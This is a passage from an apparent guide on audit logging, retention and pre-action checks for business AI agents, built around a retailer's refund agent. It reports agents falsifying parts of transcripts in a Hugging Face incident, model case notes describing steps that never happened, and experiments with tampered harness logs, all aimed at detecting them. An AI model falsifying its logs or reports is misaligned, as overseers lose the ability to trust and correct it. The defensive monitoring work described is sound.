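Suppose the retailer's refund agent asks a warehouse company's agent to collect the broken armchair. The warehouse will not accept a token from the retailer's authorization server unless the two companies have arranged it, and it may log only that "the retailer" asked for a collection. Its gateway may also discard the retailer's trace identifier and start a new one, which the W3C standard allows at the edge of a company's network. If the warehouse then collects two armchairs, each company has a complete record of its own actions, but there may be no shared identifier linking the two records.

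A contract between them could fix the following points:

- a collection number that both companies record, whatever happens to the trace identifier
- the names under which each company's agents appear in the other's log, down to the individual agent
- times in coordinated universal time, with a limit on how far a clock may drift
- the entries that each company will hand over when the other quotes a collection number
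- a person on each side who must answer such a request, and how quickly
- a duty to tell the other company when one of its credentials turns up where it shouldn't

The collection number takes the least work to adopt and helps the most, because businesses already exchange order numbers. They can also agree more easily to share the entries for one number than a whole log, which would expose other customers' records. The named person matters because a report can wait in an inbox, as OpenAI's email to Services Australia did for almost 36 hours.

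A company that reports a stolen credential to another company by email puts it in two more mailboxes. The companies can exchange hashes instead. If the hashes match, both companies hold the same credential. When the credential is a long random key, anyone who intercepts the message learns nothing usable. Hashing doesn't protect card numbers, because a thief could hash every possible number and look for the match.

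Contracts cover organisations that deal with each other, but OpenAI and the Medicare agency had no dealings. An agent's owner can also publish the network addresses its agents use and a security contact who answers at any hour. An administrator at an organisation that has never heard of the owner would then at least know whom to call about unfamiliar traffic in a log.

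## Protecting records from loss and alteration

A shared identifier lets the finance manager find the 24 entries for one refund, but it doesn't show whether they are accurate or whether a 25th is missing. The reliability of the record depends on who wrote the entries and who could change them afterwards.

### Who writes the record

When an agent issues a refund, the model inside the agent, the software that runs the model, and the system the agent calls can each leave a separate record of it.

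The model's account is the text it writes about its own work, such as a closing case note that reads "checked billing, no earlier refund, paid $48". The note may leave out a step or describe a search that never happened, because nothing ensures that it matches the calls the model made.

The software around the model, often called a harness, sends the tool calls and usually writes the log. The log is better evidence than the note because ordinary code writes each entry as the call goes out, but that code can omit events. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran an unmodified copy of SWE-agent, a widely used programming agent, and kept a separate record of the messages between the software and its model. SWE-agent accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent three in one reply, the software rejected the reply and asked for a single call, then saved a log that contained neither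 the reply nor the rejection. Rejections like this left gaps in 19 of 28 runs with one company's model, and every log looked complete. Across all the agents tested, 33 of 365 unaltered logs would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those 33 came from SWE-agent.

The system that the agent calls can log only what reaches it. The retailer's payment system has no record of a request that the agent's software refused to send, or of the billing search that should have come before the payment, but it has the best record of whether money moved.

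In another experiment, Dai and colleagues made an agent's software change a failed test result to a pass before the result reached the model or the log, so the model's account and the log were wrong in the same way. A separate record of the programs running on the machine still had the test's failure code, which exposed the change in all 11 runs where the test had failed. If the refund agent's software misread a declined payment as accepted, the model would tell the customer that the money was on its way, and the log would record the payment as accepted. Only the payment system's entry would show that nothing had been paid.

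Few agents come with a second program that writes records of what they do. Dai and colleagues audited 16 agent frameworks, the ready-made software on which developers build agents, and found that in all of them only the software that runs the agent writes the records. They had a language model read the source code, and a model from another company agreed with 15 of its 16 verdicts. The audit does not cover what companies add around the frameworks, such as a payment provider's own log.

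METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents in the Hugging Face incident had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors saw, but METR did not check this because confirming OpenAI's report was outside the investigation's scope.

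### Comparing two records

Reading a log carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second record. Dai and colleagues made one alteration in each of 115 logs, then asked AI models and people to judge whether these and other, untouched logs had been changed. One model flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the untouched ones. Another flagged 85% of the altered logs, but also 42% of the untouched ones. Human readers, judging by majority vote of three, flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the untouched ones.

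A mechanical comparison of the log with the separate record did much better. It looked for entries that appeared in only one of them. It found the alterations in 64 of 66 altered logs from a model it had not been tested on before, and raised no false alarms on 84 untouched logs. In an earlier round, using the exceptions written in advance, it flagged 37 of 115 untouched logs, mostly because one harmless kind of entry never reached the separate record. A company will therefore probably need to adjust its rules before it can rely on such a check. The tests covered only programming tasks of up to seven minutes.

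The retailer can run the same comparison on its 500 daily refunds by matching refund numbers. If a payment has no entry from the agent's software, either the software failed to log it or somebody else used the login. If an entry has no payment, the request never took effect.

Each entry should count as a match only once. If the payment system pays refund R-5502 twice, a check that tests only whether each payment has a matching request will pass both payments. Dai and colleagues found this flaw in their own check when they had a model try to evade it. Copies of genuine text got through in all 35 attempts. After a one-line change limited each genuine entry to one match, all 50 further attempts failed.

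### Four levels of protection

A second writer helps with entries that were wrong or missing from the start, but somebody may also change a correct entry later. Nian and colleagues grade protection against such changes on four levels.

| Level | Protection | What somebody with access could still do |
|---|---|---|
| 0. None | No means of checking | Change or delete any entry unnoticed |
| 1. Append-only | Nobody can delete or reorder entries | Change the contents of an entry |
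| 2. Hash-chained | Each entry depends on the one before | Rebuild the chain from the changed entry onwards |
| 3. Signed | Outsiders can check a digital signature on entries or batches | Sign a false entry, if they hold the key |

Only two of the existing approaches that Nian and colleagues surveyed had any tamper-evident protection, which makes later changes to a record detectable. This protection detects only changes made after it is added. If the retailer signs its October log in December, the signature can reveal changes made after the signing, but not a change made in November.

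The levels rank how well a record is protected after it is written, so a higher level doesn't always mean better evidence. A plain entry in a payment company's system, which the retailer's staff can't edit, may be stronger proof of a payment than a signed entry written by the agent's own software.

### A chain of three refunds

A hash chain uses each entry's fingerprint to calculate the next entry's fingerprint. Real systems use a hash function such as SHA-256. A simpler version that a reader can check by hand multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the refund amount and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts from 001.

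| Entry | Refund | Previous fingerprint | Calculation | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $48 | 001 | 7 × 1 + 48 = 55 | 055 |
| 2 | $340 | 055 | 7 × 55 + 340 = 725 | 725 |
| 3 | $62 | 725 | 7 × 725 + 62 = 5137 | 137 |

An employee who forgot to get approval for the $340 armchair refund changes the amount to $190, which is below the $200 limit. Anyone who repeats the calculation for entry 2 gets 7 × 55 + 190 = 575, but the entry still has 725, so the check fails.

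The employee could also replace 725 with 575. Entry 2 would then be consistent, but entry 3 would still list 725 as the previous fingerprint, so the check would fail one line later. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling agents' tool calls, includes a checker that reports the first break in the chain and distinguishes these two failures. It also detects gaps in the entry numbers.

To get past both checks, the employee also has to recalculate entry 3, which gives 7 × 575 + 62 = 4087, or 087. The whole chain is then consistent, and only someone who remembers that it used to end in 137 can tell that it has changed. A computer can recalculate thousands of later entries in moments.

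The three-digit fingerprint is far too weak for real use, because a refund of $1,340 in entry 2 would also give 725. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find a second entry with the same fingerprint.

### What a chain cannot show

A hash chain locks in whatever the software wrote, whether or not it was true. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to a programming agent's software and then made the software write false logs. In 14 runs the software left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

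Signing doesn't solve this either. In Zhao's law-firm example, the agent's log is chained and signed, and it passes every check even though it has no entry for the fourth email.

Zhao proves the general point by comparing two possible histories. In one, the agent makes two payments, both with approval. In the other, it also makes a third without approval and leaves it out of the log. The agent's log is identical in both, so no check of that log can reveal which history took place. Copying the log's fingerprints to an outside party does not help, because the missing payment never affected them. An independent payment log would differ between the two histories, as long as every payment goes through the payment system and that system logs accurately.

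A company needs less evidence to disprove a claim than to support it. To disprove "every refund above $200 had approval", a retailer needs one refund above $200 and a complete approval log that contains no approval for it. To support the claim, it needs a record that would have shown any such refund made without approval, and the agent's own log can't serve as that record.

A chain also can't show that its end is missing. If somebody deletes entry 3, the first two entries still form a valid chain.

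### Copies outside the administrator's control

To expose a rebuilt or shortened chain, the company can send its latest fingerprint to an outside party at regular intervals, which is called anchoring. If the outside party holds 137 as the fingerprint for entry 3, a log that shows 087 for that entry can't be the original. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the customer's name or the refund.

*aiAuthZ* suggests keeping a fingerprint of the records either in storage that blocks changes and deletions for a set period or in a transparency log, a public list that can only be added to. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) also suggests trusted timestamping services, which certify that a fingerprint existed at a given time. It warns that when an organisation runs its own append-only log, others still have to trust that organisation.

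The more often the retailer sends a fingerprint, the fewer entries somebody could rewrite. The refund agent makes about 1,500 calls an hour, so with hourly fingerprints, up to about 1,500 entries are open to change just before the next one. With one fingerprint a day, all 12,000 of the day's entries would be open to change until the evening.

An anchor can show that a log has changed, but not what the original contained. The retailer therefore also needs a second copy of the entries, managed by an administrator who doesn't run the agent, because one person who administered the agent, the log and the copy could change all three. The agent's login should only be able to add entries to the log, and the agent's software should have no access to the signing key.

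In a small company, one person may well do all of this, but suppliers can then provide some of the separation. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that whoever operates their separate record could rewrite it, so they retrieved the model provider's copies of all 708 model calls in one set of runs and found that every copy matched theirs exactly. The retailer's payment company probably has comparable records of each refund, but the retailer should find out before a dispute whether it can get them.

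### Losing records by accident

Entries also disappear without anyone meaning to hide them. The examples below use invented settings for the refund agent.

| Cause | Example | Sign of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The log store keeps one billing query in ten to save money | The store's settings |
| Rate limit | The store accepts 60 entries a minute and discards the rest | Counts fall short at busy times |
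| Truncated field | The store cuts each billing result after 250 characters | Many results end at exactly 250 characters |
| Delivery failure | The network fails and the agent's software gives up after three attempts | Missing numbers, if the software numbers its entries |
| Product defect | The software never logs calls that it refuses | Usually none, without a second record |

A rate limit well above an agent's average can still cause the log store to discard important entries. The agent averages 25 calls a minute over an eight-hour day, and the limit is 60. On the morning after a delivery of faulty lamps, it may make 90 calls a minute, and the store then discards a third of the entries. Customers are also most likely to ask twice for the same refund during those hours.

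A truncated field is harder to notice than an empty one. The retailer would count the billing result as recorded, and its fidelity score wouldn't change. If the earlier refund is at the end of a long list of charges, truncation removes the one line the finance manager needs.

Numbering reveals lost entries only if the agent's software numbers each entry before sending it. If the log store numbers entries as they arrive and the entry that would have been 812 is lost on the way, the next one becomes 812 and no gap appears. *Agent Flight Recorder* states the same limit for its own design, which protects the events it receives but does not guarantee that every event reaches it.

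Suppliers' products can also leave gaps in records. Microsoft 365 Copilot's audit records omitted some of the files the assistant had used until a fix in August 2025, according to *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (TonyRedmond, 2025). An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* adds that Microsoft did not notify customers. A company that learns of such a defect should mark the affected period in its own records, because the fix doesn't restore the missing entries and an investigator may later read an empty log as proof that the assistant opened nothing.

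### When logging fails

If the retailer's log store stops accepting entries, the agent can either keep working without a full record or stop and leave customers waiting. The retailer should decide which in advance, because during an outage the person on duty will be under pressure to keep serving customers.

| Tier | Response | For continuing | For stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reading and drafting | Continue, and store entries on the agent's machine to send later | Nothing changes and nothing leaves the company | Nobody could later show whose files the agent had read |
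| 2. Changes with a low limit or that the company can undo | Continue for a short, fixed time, then stop | The company can find and correct most mistakes | Mistakes add up, and the records needed to find them are missing |
| 3. Actions nobody can reliably undo | Stop | A customer or colleague has to wait | Nobody could show that the action had approval |

The fixed time in tier 2 should depend on the largest loss the retailer would accept. The agent sends about 62 refunds an hour, and none can exceed $200 without approval. An hour without logging therefore puts at most about $12,500 at risk, and closer to $3,000 if most refunds are the size of the lamp's. This assumes the payment system is still keeping its own log. If that log has failed too, the agent should stop sending refunds immediately.

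Entries waiting on the agent's machine are unprotected until they reach the log store, since the agent's software could change them. That is acceptable for reads during a short outage, but not for tier 3 actions, which need approval on record before they happen.

Letting an agent continue when its log fails gives anyone who wants to hide something a reason to make the log fail, while stopping the agent gives the same reason to anyone who wants to disrupt the business. For payments, concealment is usually the greater danger, but the right rule depends on more than the tier. An agent that blocks fraudulent payments, for example, may do more harm by stopping than by working for an hour without a log.

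The program in front of the payment system should enforce the rule, since the agent might not. It can wait for the log store to confirm the first entry before it releases the payment. This adds a short delay to each call. When logging fails, the agent should also finish or cancel any refunds it has already begun, so that no customer receives a confirmation without the money.

After an outage, somebody has to record when it began and ended and compare the payments made during it with the surviving records. In Zhao's example, a storage migration destroys an hour of the permission server's log, and one email from that hour has no approval in any remaining record. Zhao argues that reporting a violation would be an error because the approval may have existed. The auditor should report the email as undecidable and the lost log as a separate failure of record-keeping.

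## Deciding how long to keep records and in what detail

The retailer deletes old log entries every day on a schedule, so it has to choose a retention period, which is how long it keeps a record before deleting it. If the period is too short, evidence is deleted before investigators look for it. If it is too long, the retailer stores years of customers' addresses and complaints that it no longer uses and that somebody could steal.

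### Outlasting the time to discovery

The retention period must be longer than the time it takes to discover that a record is needed plus the time it takes to save it, because deletion continues until somebody stops it. If the finance manager notices a duplicate refund 25 days after it was issued and the billing administrator takes another week to save the entries, they will already have been deleted from a 30-day log.

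The table applies four possible retention periods to incidents from 2026. It shows whether the record of the first event would still have existed when the organisation learned it needed that record.

| First event | Who needed the record | Age of the event by then | 30 days | 60 days | 90 days | 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the Medicare portal | OpenAI | 54 days | Lost | Kept | Kept | Kept |
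| Access to the Medicare portal | Services Australia | 83 days | Lost | Lost | Kept | Kept |
| First unexpected write before the Hugging Face breach | OpenAI | 91 days | Lost | Lost | Lost | Kept |
| Anthropic's January incident | Anthropic | Over 180 days | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost |

In the Hugging Face case, a 90-day retention period would have lost the record of the first write by one day if OpenAI had waited until 20 July to save its logs. Saving everything on 5 July, when staff opened a security incident, would have preserved it, because the write was then only 76 days old. With a 60-day period, the oldest entries left on 20 July would have dated from 21 May. Investigators could easily have concluded that the trouble began in late May, because nothing in a shortened log shows that earlier entries are missing.

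In the Medicare case, Services Australia staff confirmed the weakness 88 days after the access, so a log kept for 90 days would have left them two days to save the evidence.

A company can't safely base its retention period on how long it took to detect past problems. If it deletes everything after 60 days, it will rarely discover a problem older than that, so 60 days will look like plenty. It's better to base the period on the slowest ways a mistake could come to light, such as a yearly audit, a customer's late complaint or a message from another company.

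### The system that deletes first

A trace that spans several systems becomes incomplete as soon as one of them deletes its entries. Suppose the retailer's payment system keeps entries for seven years, the customer record system for one year, the email system for 90 days, the billing system for 30 days and the document store's new read log for 14 days. The finance manager noticed the duplicate refund after three weeks. The billing entries would have had nine days left, but the entries showing which refund policy the agent read would already have been deleted.

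Suppliers' default settings vary just as widely. In 2025, Google Cloud kept most ordinary logs for 30 days and records of administrators' changes for 400 days. Amazon's CloudTrail let customers look back over 90 days of management events, such as creating a server, but its standard history left out reads of individual stored files. Microsoft 365 kept standard audit records for 180 days. OpenAI stored API responses for 30 days by default, which limits their use as a second record. Suppliers change these settings and often sell longer retention, so the person responsible should check the current periods in the company's own account.

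In a report on a scientific meeting in Singapore, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe responsibility for managing agents' risks as spread across developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects. Any of them may store part of a trace under its own retention schedule. The retailer can avoid depending on them by copying each entry to its own log store as it arrives and applying one schedule there.

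For permissions, policy versions and the list of names each agent uses, the retention period should start when the item stops applying. For example, the head of customer service might sign a permission on 1 January that lasts until 31 December. If the log deletes entries 180 days after their creation, the record of this permission will disappear around the end of June, while the agent is still acting on it.

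### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act distinguishes providers, who develop AI systems or have them developed, from deployers, who use them in their work. Its logging duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events over their lifetime, but it doesn't require anyone to keep the logs for that long. The article, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, sets minimum log contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification. These include the start and end of each use and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the logs have to help people identify risks and monitor the system.

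Article 19, reproduced on the law firm activeMind.legal's site, covers providers, and the European Commission's *Article 26* page covers deployers. Both groups must keep a system's automatically generated logs for a period appropriate to its intended purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Financial institutions that already have record-keeping duties under EU financial law keep the logs with those records.

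Six months is therefore a minimum, and it may be too short for a company whose mistakes usually surface after a year. Anthropic's January incident would have outlasted a six-month retention period.

Both duties also cover only logs under the company's control. If a supplier hosts the agent and gives the retailer only a dashboard, the supplier may be the only one that controls the log, so the retailer's contract has to set how long the supplier keeps it and how the retailer gets a copy. The wording refers to logs that the AI system itself generates, which on a plain reading excludes the billing database and the payment system, whose entries provide the independent record of what the agent did.

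Article 21 of the Act, in the Council of the European Union's 2024 text, requires providers to give a competent authority access to the logs they control if the authority makes a reasoned request. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, lets the Commission's AI Office order the companies it supervises to keep data and documents it needs for an investigation. The AI Office can impose a fine up to five years after an infringement, or after the end of a continuing one. A company that deletes its logs after six months may have met the retention duty but have no logs to defend itself with if the AI Office seeks a fine in year four.

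None of these logging duties applies yet. The National Law Review reports that the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026. The Omnibus postpones the high-risk rules, including Articles 12, 19 and 26, to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. Systems already in use on those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A company that replaces the model inside its agent every few months may lose this exemption. The Omnibus also amends many other articles, so a policy drafted from the 2024 text will need checking against the new wording before the rules apply.

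### Which business agents count as high-risk

Annex III lists uses in eight areas, including employment, education, credit and law enforcement. Customer refunds are not on the list.

| Agent's job | In Annex III? |
|---|---|
| Refund broken lamps | No |
| Summarise meetings and book travel | No |
| Filter job applications | Yes |
| Assign warehouse shifts according to each worker's behaviour | Yes |
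| Judge customers' creditworthiness before letting them pay by instalments | Yes |
| Detect financial fraud | Exempt from the entry on credit |

A listed system can still fall outside the class if it poses no significant risk and does something limited, such as a narrow procedural task. This exception never applies to systems that profile people.

Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which is the use that the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), high-risk uses would count as part of that purpose if the provider presents the system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude them. Excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising suggested otherwise. The retailer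 could therefore be deploying a high-risk system because of how its supplier advertised it, even though the retailer uses it only to refund lamps. The guidelines are a non-binding consultation draft, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

The retailer could also bring its refund agent into the high-risk class by giving it a new job, such as deciding which customers may pay for an armchair by instalments. That job involves judging creditworthiness, and a company that changes a system's purpose in this way also takes on the provider's duties. Dividing the decision among several agents probably wouldn't keep them out of the class. Enzai, which sells AI governance software, quotes a passage from the draft guidelines that extends the class to agents whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose.

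### Financial and health records

A business agent outside the AI Act may still handle records that another law protects. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4 requires stockbroking firms to keep some records, such as ledgers, for six years and others, including business communications, for three. The records must be easy to access for the first two years. A firm that stores them electronically must either use storage that nobody can overwrite or keep an audit trail that lets it recreate altered or deleted records.

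The security rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, requires hospitals, insurers and their contractors to have a way to record and examine activity in systems that contain electronic patient data. A separate provision requires them to keep the rule's required documentation for six years from when it was created or last in effect, whichever is later. It is debatable whether every line of an access log counts as documentation, so many organisations keep the logs for six years to be safe.

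Both rules predate AI agents, and both attach the duty to the record or the data. If a broker's agent emails a client about a trade, the firm should expect the email to count as a business communication, just as an employee's would. It is less clear whether the duty also covers the searches the agent ran before writing the email or a draft it discarded. A firm should get its regulator's view on that before it sets a deletion date, because it can't recover what it has deleted.

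### Reasons to delete

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires a company to collect no more personal data than it needs for its purpose and to keep data that identifies people no longer than necessary. It doesn't set a number of days, so the company has to choose a period and be able to justify it. A specific reason, such as a yearly audit that finds duplicate refunds up to 14 months late, is a much stronger justification than the chance that the data might be needed one day, because it connects the period to a purpose. People can also ask a company to erase their data, but the company may refuse if another law requires it to keep the data or if it needs the data for a legal claim.

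A full record of a refund contains the personal data the agent read, including the customer's name, address, order history and earlier complaints. A photograph of a broken lamp may show the inside of somebody's home, and the customer may mention an injury, which is health data and has stronger protection. At 500 refunds a day, a thief who copied all the full records would get 15,000 cases if records were kept for a month, 90,000 if kept for 180 days and nearly 1.1 million if kept for six years.

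If the agent's software saves every request in full, the log will also contain the token or key used to access each system. Anyone who stole the log could then get into the billing database as well as read a history of its use. Tokens that expire after ten minutes limit the damage, but a permanent key in an old log still works until somebody replaces it.

In a lawsuit, a court can make a company hand over its stored records to the opponent. These may include the agent's records of other customers and any reasoning text the company has kept. Courts can also stop a company from deleting records. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by the *New York Times* and other publishers, a US judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order affected users who thought their chats were gone, although they had no part in the dispute.

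### Keeping proof without the content

Five measures reduce the exposure, and each of them also affects what the record can prove.

**Redaction** removes sensitive text before the software writes the entry. It works well for tokens, because they appear in a known place in each request. It is less reliable for free text, since a customer can type a card number anywhere in a complaint. It can also remove too much: if the software blanks out the card number, nobody can later check whether a refund went to the card used for the purchase, as the rule requires.

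Hashes can replace the content when people only need to compare two values. The retailer could log a hash of the card number used for the payment and another of the card number that received the refund, and an auditor could check whether they match. Card numbers are guessable, so the hash has to be keyed, meaning it also depends on a secret that isn't in the log.

**Field encryption** scrambles the sensitive parts of an entry and leaves the time, the actor and the outcome readable. If the retailer uses a separate key for each customer, it can make one customer's details unreadable everywhere, including in backups, by destroying that customer's key. Losing a key by accident has the same effect, so someone other than the agent's administrator should keep a copy.

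**Restricted access** lets a reviewer read summaries freely but requires a case number to open the full content. Each time someone opens the full content, that should be logged too, because the log store is another system that holds customer data.

A legal hold suspends deletion for particular records. It should identify the case, the order numbers and trace identifiers, every system and outside company that has entries, and the person who can lift it. It also needs a review date, because a forgotten hold keeps personal data indefinitely.

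Removing an entry from the log breaks the hash chain that protects the log from alteration. To delete content without breaking the chain, the retailer can split each entry in two. A short summary, which includes a fingerprint of the full content, goes into the chain, and the content itself goes into a separate store. Deleting the content doesn't change the summary, so the chain still passes its check. If a customer later produces a copy of the deleted text, the retailer can use the fingerprint to check whether it is genuine.

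A result such as "no earlier refund" is even easier to guess than a card number. The software should therefore add a long random number to the content before calculating the fingerprint, store the number with the content and delete both together.

The summaries eventually reach the end of their own retention period. In the three-digit chain of three refunds, the retailer could delete entry 1 and keep only its fingerprint, 055. Anyone could still use that fingerprint to check entry 2, because 7 × 55 + 340 gives 725.

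### Storage for 12,000 calls a day

Suppose a full record of one call, including its arguments and complete output, takes 40 kilobytes, and a summary takes 2. Amazon's US list price for ordinary cloud storage in 2025 was about $0.023 per gigabyte a month.

| | Per day | Kept for | Total | Cost per month once full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full content, 40 KB a call | 480 MB | 180 days | 86 GB | $1.99 |
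| Summaries, 2 KB a call | 24 MB | Six years | 53 GB | $1.21 |
| Full content, 40 KB a call | 480 MB | Six years | 1,051 GB | $24.18 |

The retailer could keep everything for six years for about $24 a month, or twice that with the second copy that protects against tampering. Storage cost is therefore no reason for this retailer to delete records or log only a sample. Logging only one billing query in ten would save a few dollars a month at most.

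Repeated conversation history and photographs can make the store much larger than this estimate. Agent software often sends the model the whole conversation so far at every step, and some logging tools save all of it each time. If each of the 24 calls adds 40 kilobytes, this takes 12 megabytes per refund instead of just under one, or 1,080 gigabytes over 180 days. The software can avoid this by saving only what each step adds. At 3 megabytes each, 500 photographs a day take up three times as much space as the full text of all the calls, so the retailer should store each photograph once and put only its fingerprint in the log.

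Cost matters more to a large company. At ten million calls a day, 180 days of full content would fill 72,000 gigabytes and cost about $1,650 a month at the same price.

### A schedule for each tier

Since storage is cheap, the retailer can base its retention schedule on privacy and how long problems take to detect. A summary should contain every field that the retailer's rules depend on, so that an auditor can still check whether those rules were followed after the full content is deleted. Full content is needed for questions that nobody anticipated. Anthropic needed full transcripts to find that its models' reasoning had been biased, and a summary written in January would probably not have had a field for that.

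The detection times below are invented. The retailer set the three tiers for its agent's actions, and the costs are calculated as if all 12,000 daily calls fell into one tier.

| Tier | Slowest usual way a mistake comes to light | Time to save the records | Full content | Summary | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reading and drafting | Quarterly review of what the agent read, about 105 days | 15 days | 120 days | Two years | $1.73 |
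| 2. Changes with a low limit or that the company can undo | Customer complaints and stock counts, about 150 days | 30 days | 180 days | Six years | $3.20 |
| 3. Actions nobody can reliably undo | Yearly audit, about 14 months | 30 days | 450 days | Six years | $6.18 |

The six-year period matches the two US rules and the usual time limit for contract claims in England. A retailer elsewhere would use its own country's limit. Tier 1 summaries are kept for less time because a lookup that leads to no action rarely causes a claim years later.

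A lookup that leads to an action needs the longer period. The ten billing queries in the lamp case are tier 1 calls on their own, but they explain a payment. The shared identifier links the records in a trace, so the retailer can and should keep them all for the period that applies to the highest tier in that trace. Every refund trace ends in a payment, so all the refund agent's records would follow the tier 2 schedule.

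Backups can keep data past its scheduled deletion date. If the retailer deletes full content on day 180 but its backups last another 90 days, it is keeping customers' data for 270 days and should tell them so. According to an IAPP article on the gaps in smaller companies' evidence, most mid-market companies have retention policies but often lack proof that the policies cover the AI systems in question and that somebody knows how to retrieve the logs.

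### The cost of searching

Making records searchable usually costs more than storing them. In 2025, Amazon's log service charged $0.50 per gigabyte to take in records and half a cent per gigabyte to search them. The refund agent's full content comes to 14.4 gigabytes a month, so taking it in would cost $7.20, more than twice the price of keeping all of the retailer's records in ordinary storage.

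One search through 180 days of full content would cost 43 cents. If the retailer checked five rules every hour against the whole store, it would run 3,600 searches in a 30-day month and pay about $1,550. If each check covered only the latest day's entries, the bill would fall to about $9. Routine checks should therefore run on recent entries or summaries, with searches of the full store reserved for investigations.

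Reading the records costs far more than storing them. One person needs 33 hours to read a day's entries, which costs almost $1,700 at $50 an hour. Storing the records on the tier 2 schedule costs about $38 a year. With a shared identifier, the finance manager needs to read only the 24 lines for one refund, which takes four minutes.

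## Reviewing records and stopping an agent in time

Even if the finance manager can read a refund's records quickly, the money has already left by then. *What breaks when audit logging is the main control for AI agents?*, a guide from NHIMG, a publisher that specialises in the identities of software and agents, makes this objection to relying on logs, describing logging without other limits and checks as "evidence collection after the control failure".

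The objection holds for actions that nobody can reverse, but it matters less for a badly worded case note, which a colleague can correct the next day. The retailer therefore has to check some of the refund agent's calls before they happen and can review the others afterwards. Good records help with both, because a program that checks a refund in advance needs the same fields as an auditor: the amount, the order, the card and any earlier refund.

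### Which actions to check first

The retailer can sort the agent's actions by whether it can undo them, how much harm one mistake does, and how often the agent takes them. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) uses the first two criteria in a three-step procedure, in which some rules refuse dangerous actions, others automatically allow low-risk ones, and a person decides the rest. Frequency matters because a person can judge 20 requests a day with some care but not 500.

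Suppose the retailer's agent now handles furniture as well as lamps. On a typical day it sends 480 refunds of about $48 and 20 of about $340, so the average is about $60.

| Action | Can the retailer undo it? | Harm from one mistake | Times a day | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file, invoice or policy | Nothing to undo while the data stays inside | Small | 10,500 | People review a sample afterwards |
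| Add a note to the case | Yes | Small | 500 | People review a sample afterwards |
| Refund up to $200 to the card that paid | Sometimes | Up to $200 | 480 | A program checks first, people review a sample afterwards |
| Refund above $200 | Sometimes | Up to $1,000 | 20 | A supervisor approves first |
| Email the address on the order | No | Small | 500 | A program checks the address first |
| Email any other address | No | A customer's whole file | 0 | Refuse |
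| Cancel an invoice | Yes, if finance notices | A sale missing from the books | 0 | Refuse |

The supervisor sees only 4% of the refunds, but these account for 23% of the money refunded. Finer categories would save the supervisor a little more time, but someone would have to keep their rules up to date.

The check has to cover a call's arguments as well as the tool's name. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents that manage computer systems, gives the example of a command that sets how many copies of a program run. The command is routine, but setting the number to zero switches the program off. Similarly, whether a "send refund" call is harmful depends on the amount and the card.

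Sometimes even a call's arguments are not enough to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the judgment may depend on information outside the action, as when an agent sends an email just after opening another customer's file. The checking program can use the trace identifier to look up the task's earlier calls before it decides.

A delay can also make an irreversible action reversible. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* suggests giving agents a "propose" version of every tool that acts, so that a separate system applies the change and can roll it back. The refund agent could put each refund in a queue that the payment program releases two hours later. The retailer could cancel any wrong refund it noticed within those two hours, and card refunds often take days to reach the customer anyway.

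### What a delay costs

The most a fault can cost is the number of actions an hour, times the value of each, times the hours it takes to notice the fault and stop the agent. The retailer's agent sends 500 refunds of $60 during an eight-hour working day, or $3,750 an hour, so a delay that lasts the whole working day exposes $30,000. If the same requests arrived evenly round the clock, the agent would send $1,250 an hour, and an eight-hour delay would expose $10,000.

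| Time to notice and stop | Refunds sent | Most the retailer could lose |
|---|---|---|
| 18 minutes | 19 | $1,125 |
| 90 minutes | 94 | $5,625 |
| One working day | 500 | $30,000 |
| Three weeks | 10,500 | $630,000 |

The losses reach these figures only if every refund is wrong. A fault that bad would show up in the day's total, and customers and staff would probably notice it quickly. If the agent pays one refund in a hundred twice, it loses $300 a day, which nobody would see in the total, and about $6,300 over three weeks. Limits on spending and speed work against large, sudden faults, but reviewers have to find the small, steady ones.

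The retailer can base its spending limit on the loss it would accept. If that is $5,000, the payment program lets the agent send $5,000 and then holds further refunds until a person checks the totals and renews the allowance. This happens about six times on an ordinary day. An allowance of $1,000 would need renewing 30 times a day, and the person would soon renew it without checking the totals.

A rate limit gives people time to react. An agent stuck in a loop might send a refund every second and use up $5,000 in under two minutes. When the agent is working properly, its busiest pace is just under four refunds a minute, on the morning after a delivery of faulty lamps. A limit of four refunds a minute would not slow that work, but it would make the $5,000 last about 20 minutes in a loop.

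*Containing the Autonomous Operator* proposes separate limits for each agent, each tool and each session. The retailer also needs a limit for all sessions together, since ten copies of the agent, each limited to $5,000, could send $50,000. The program in front of the payment system should enforce these limits, as it does the rule for failed logging.

### Fifty hours of review a day

If a person needs six minutes to check a refund against the photograph, the invoice and the policy, checking 500 refunds a day takes 50 hours. That is full-time work for more than six people, about half the dozen clerks the agent replaced.

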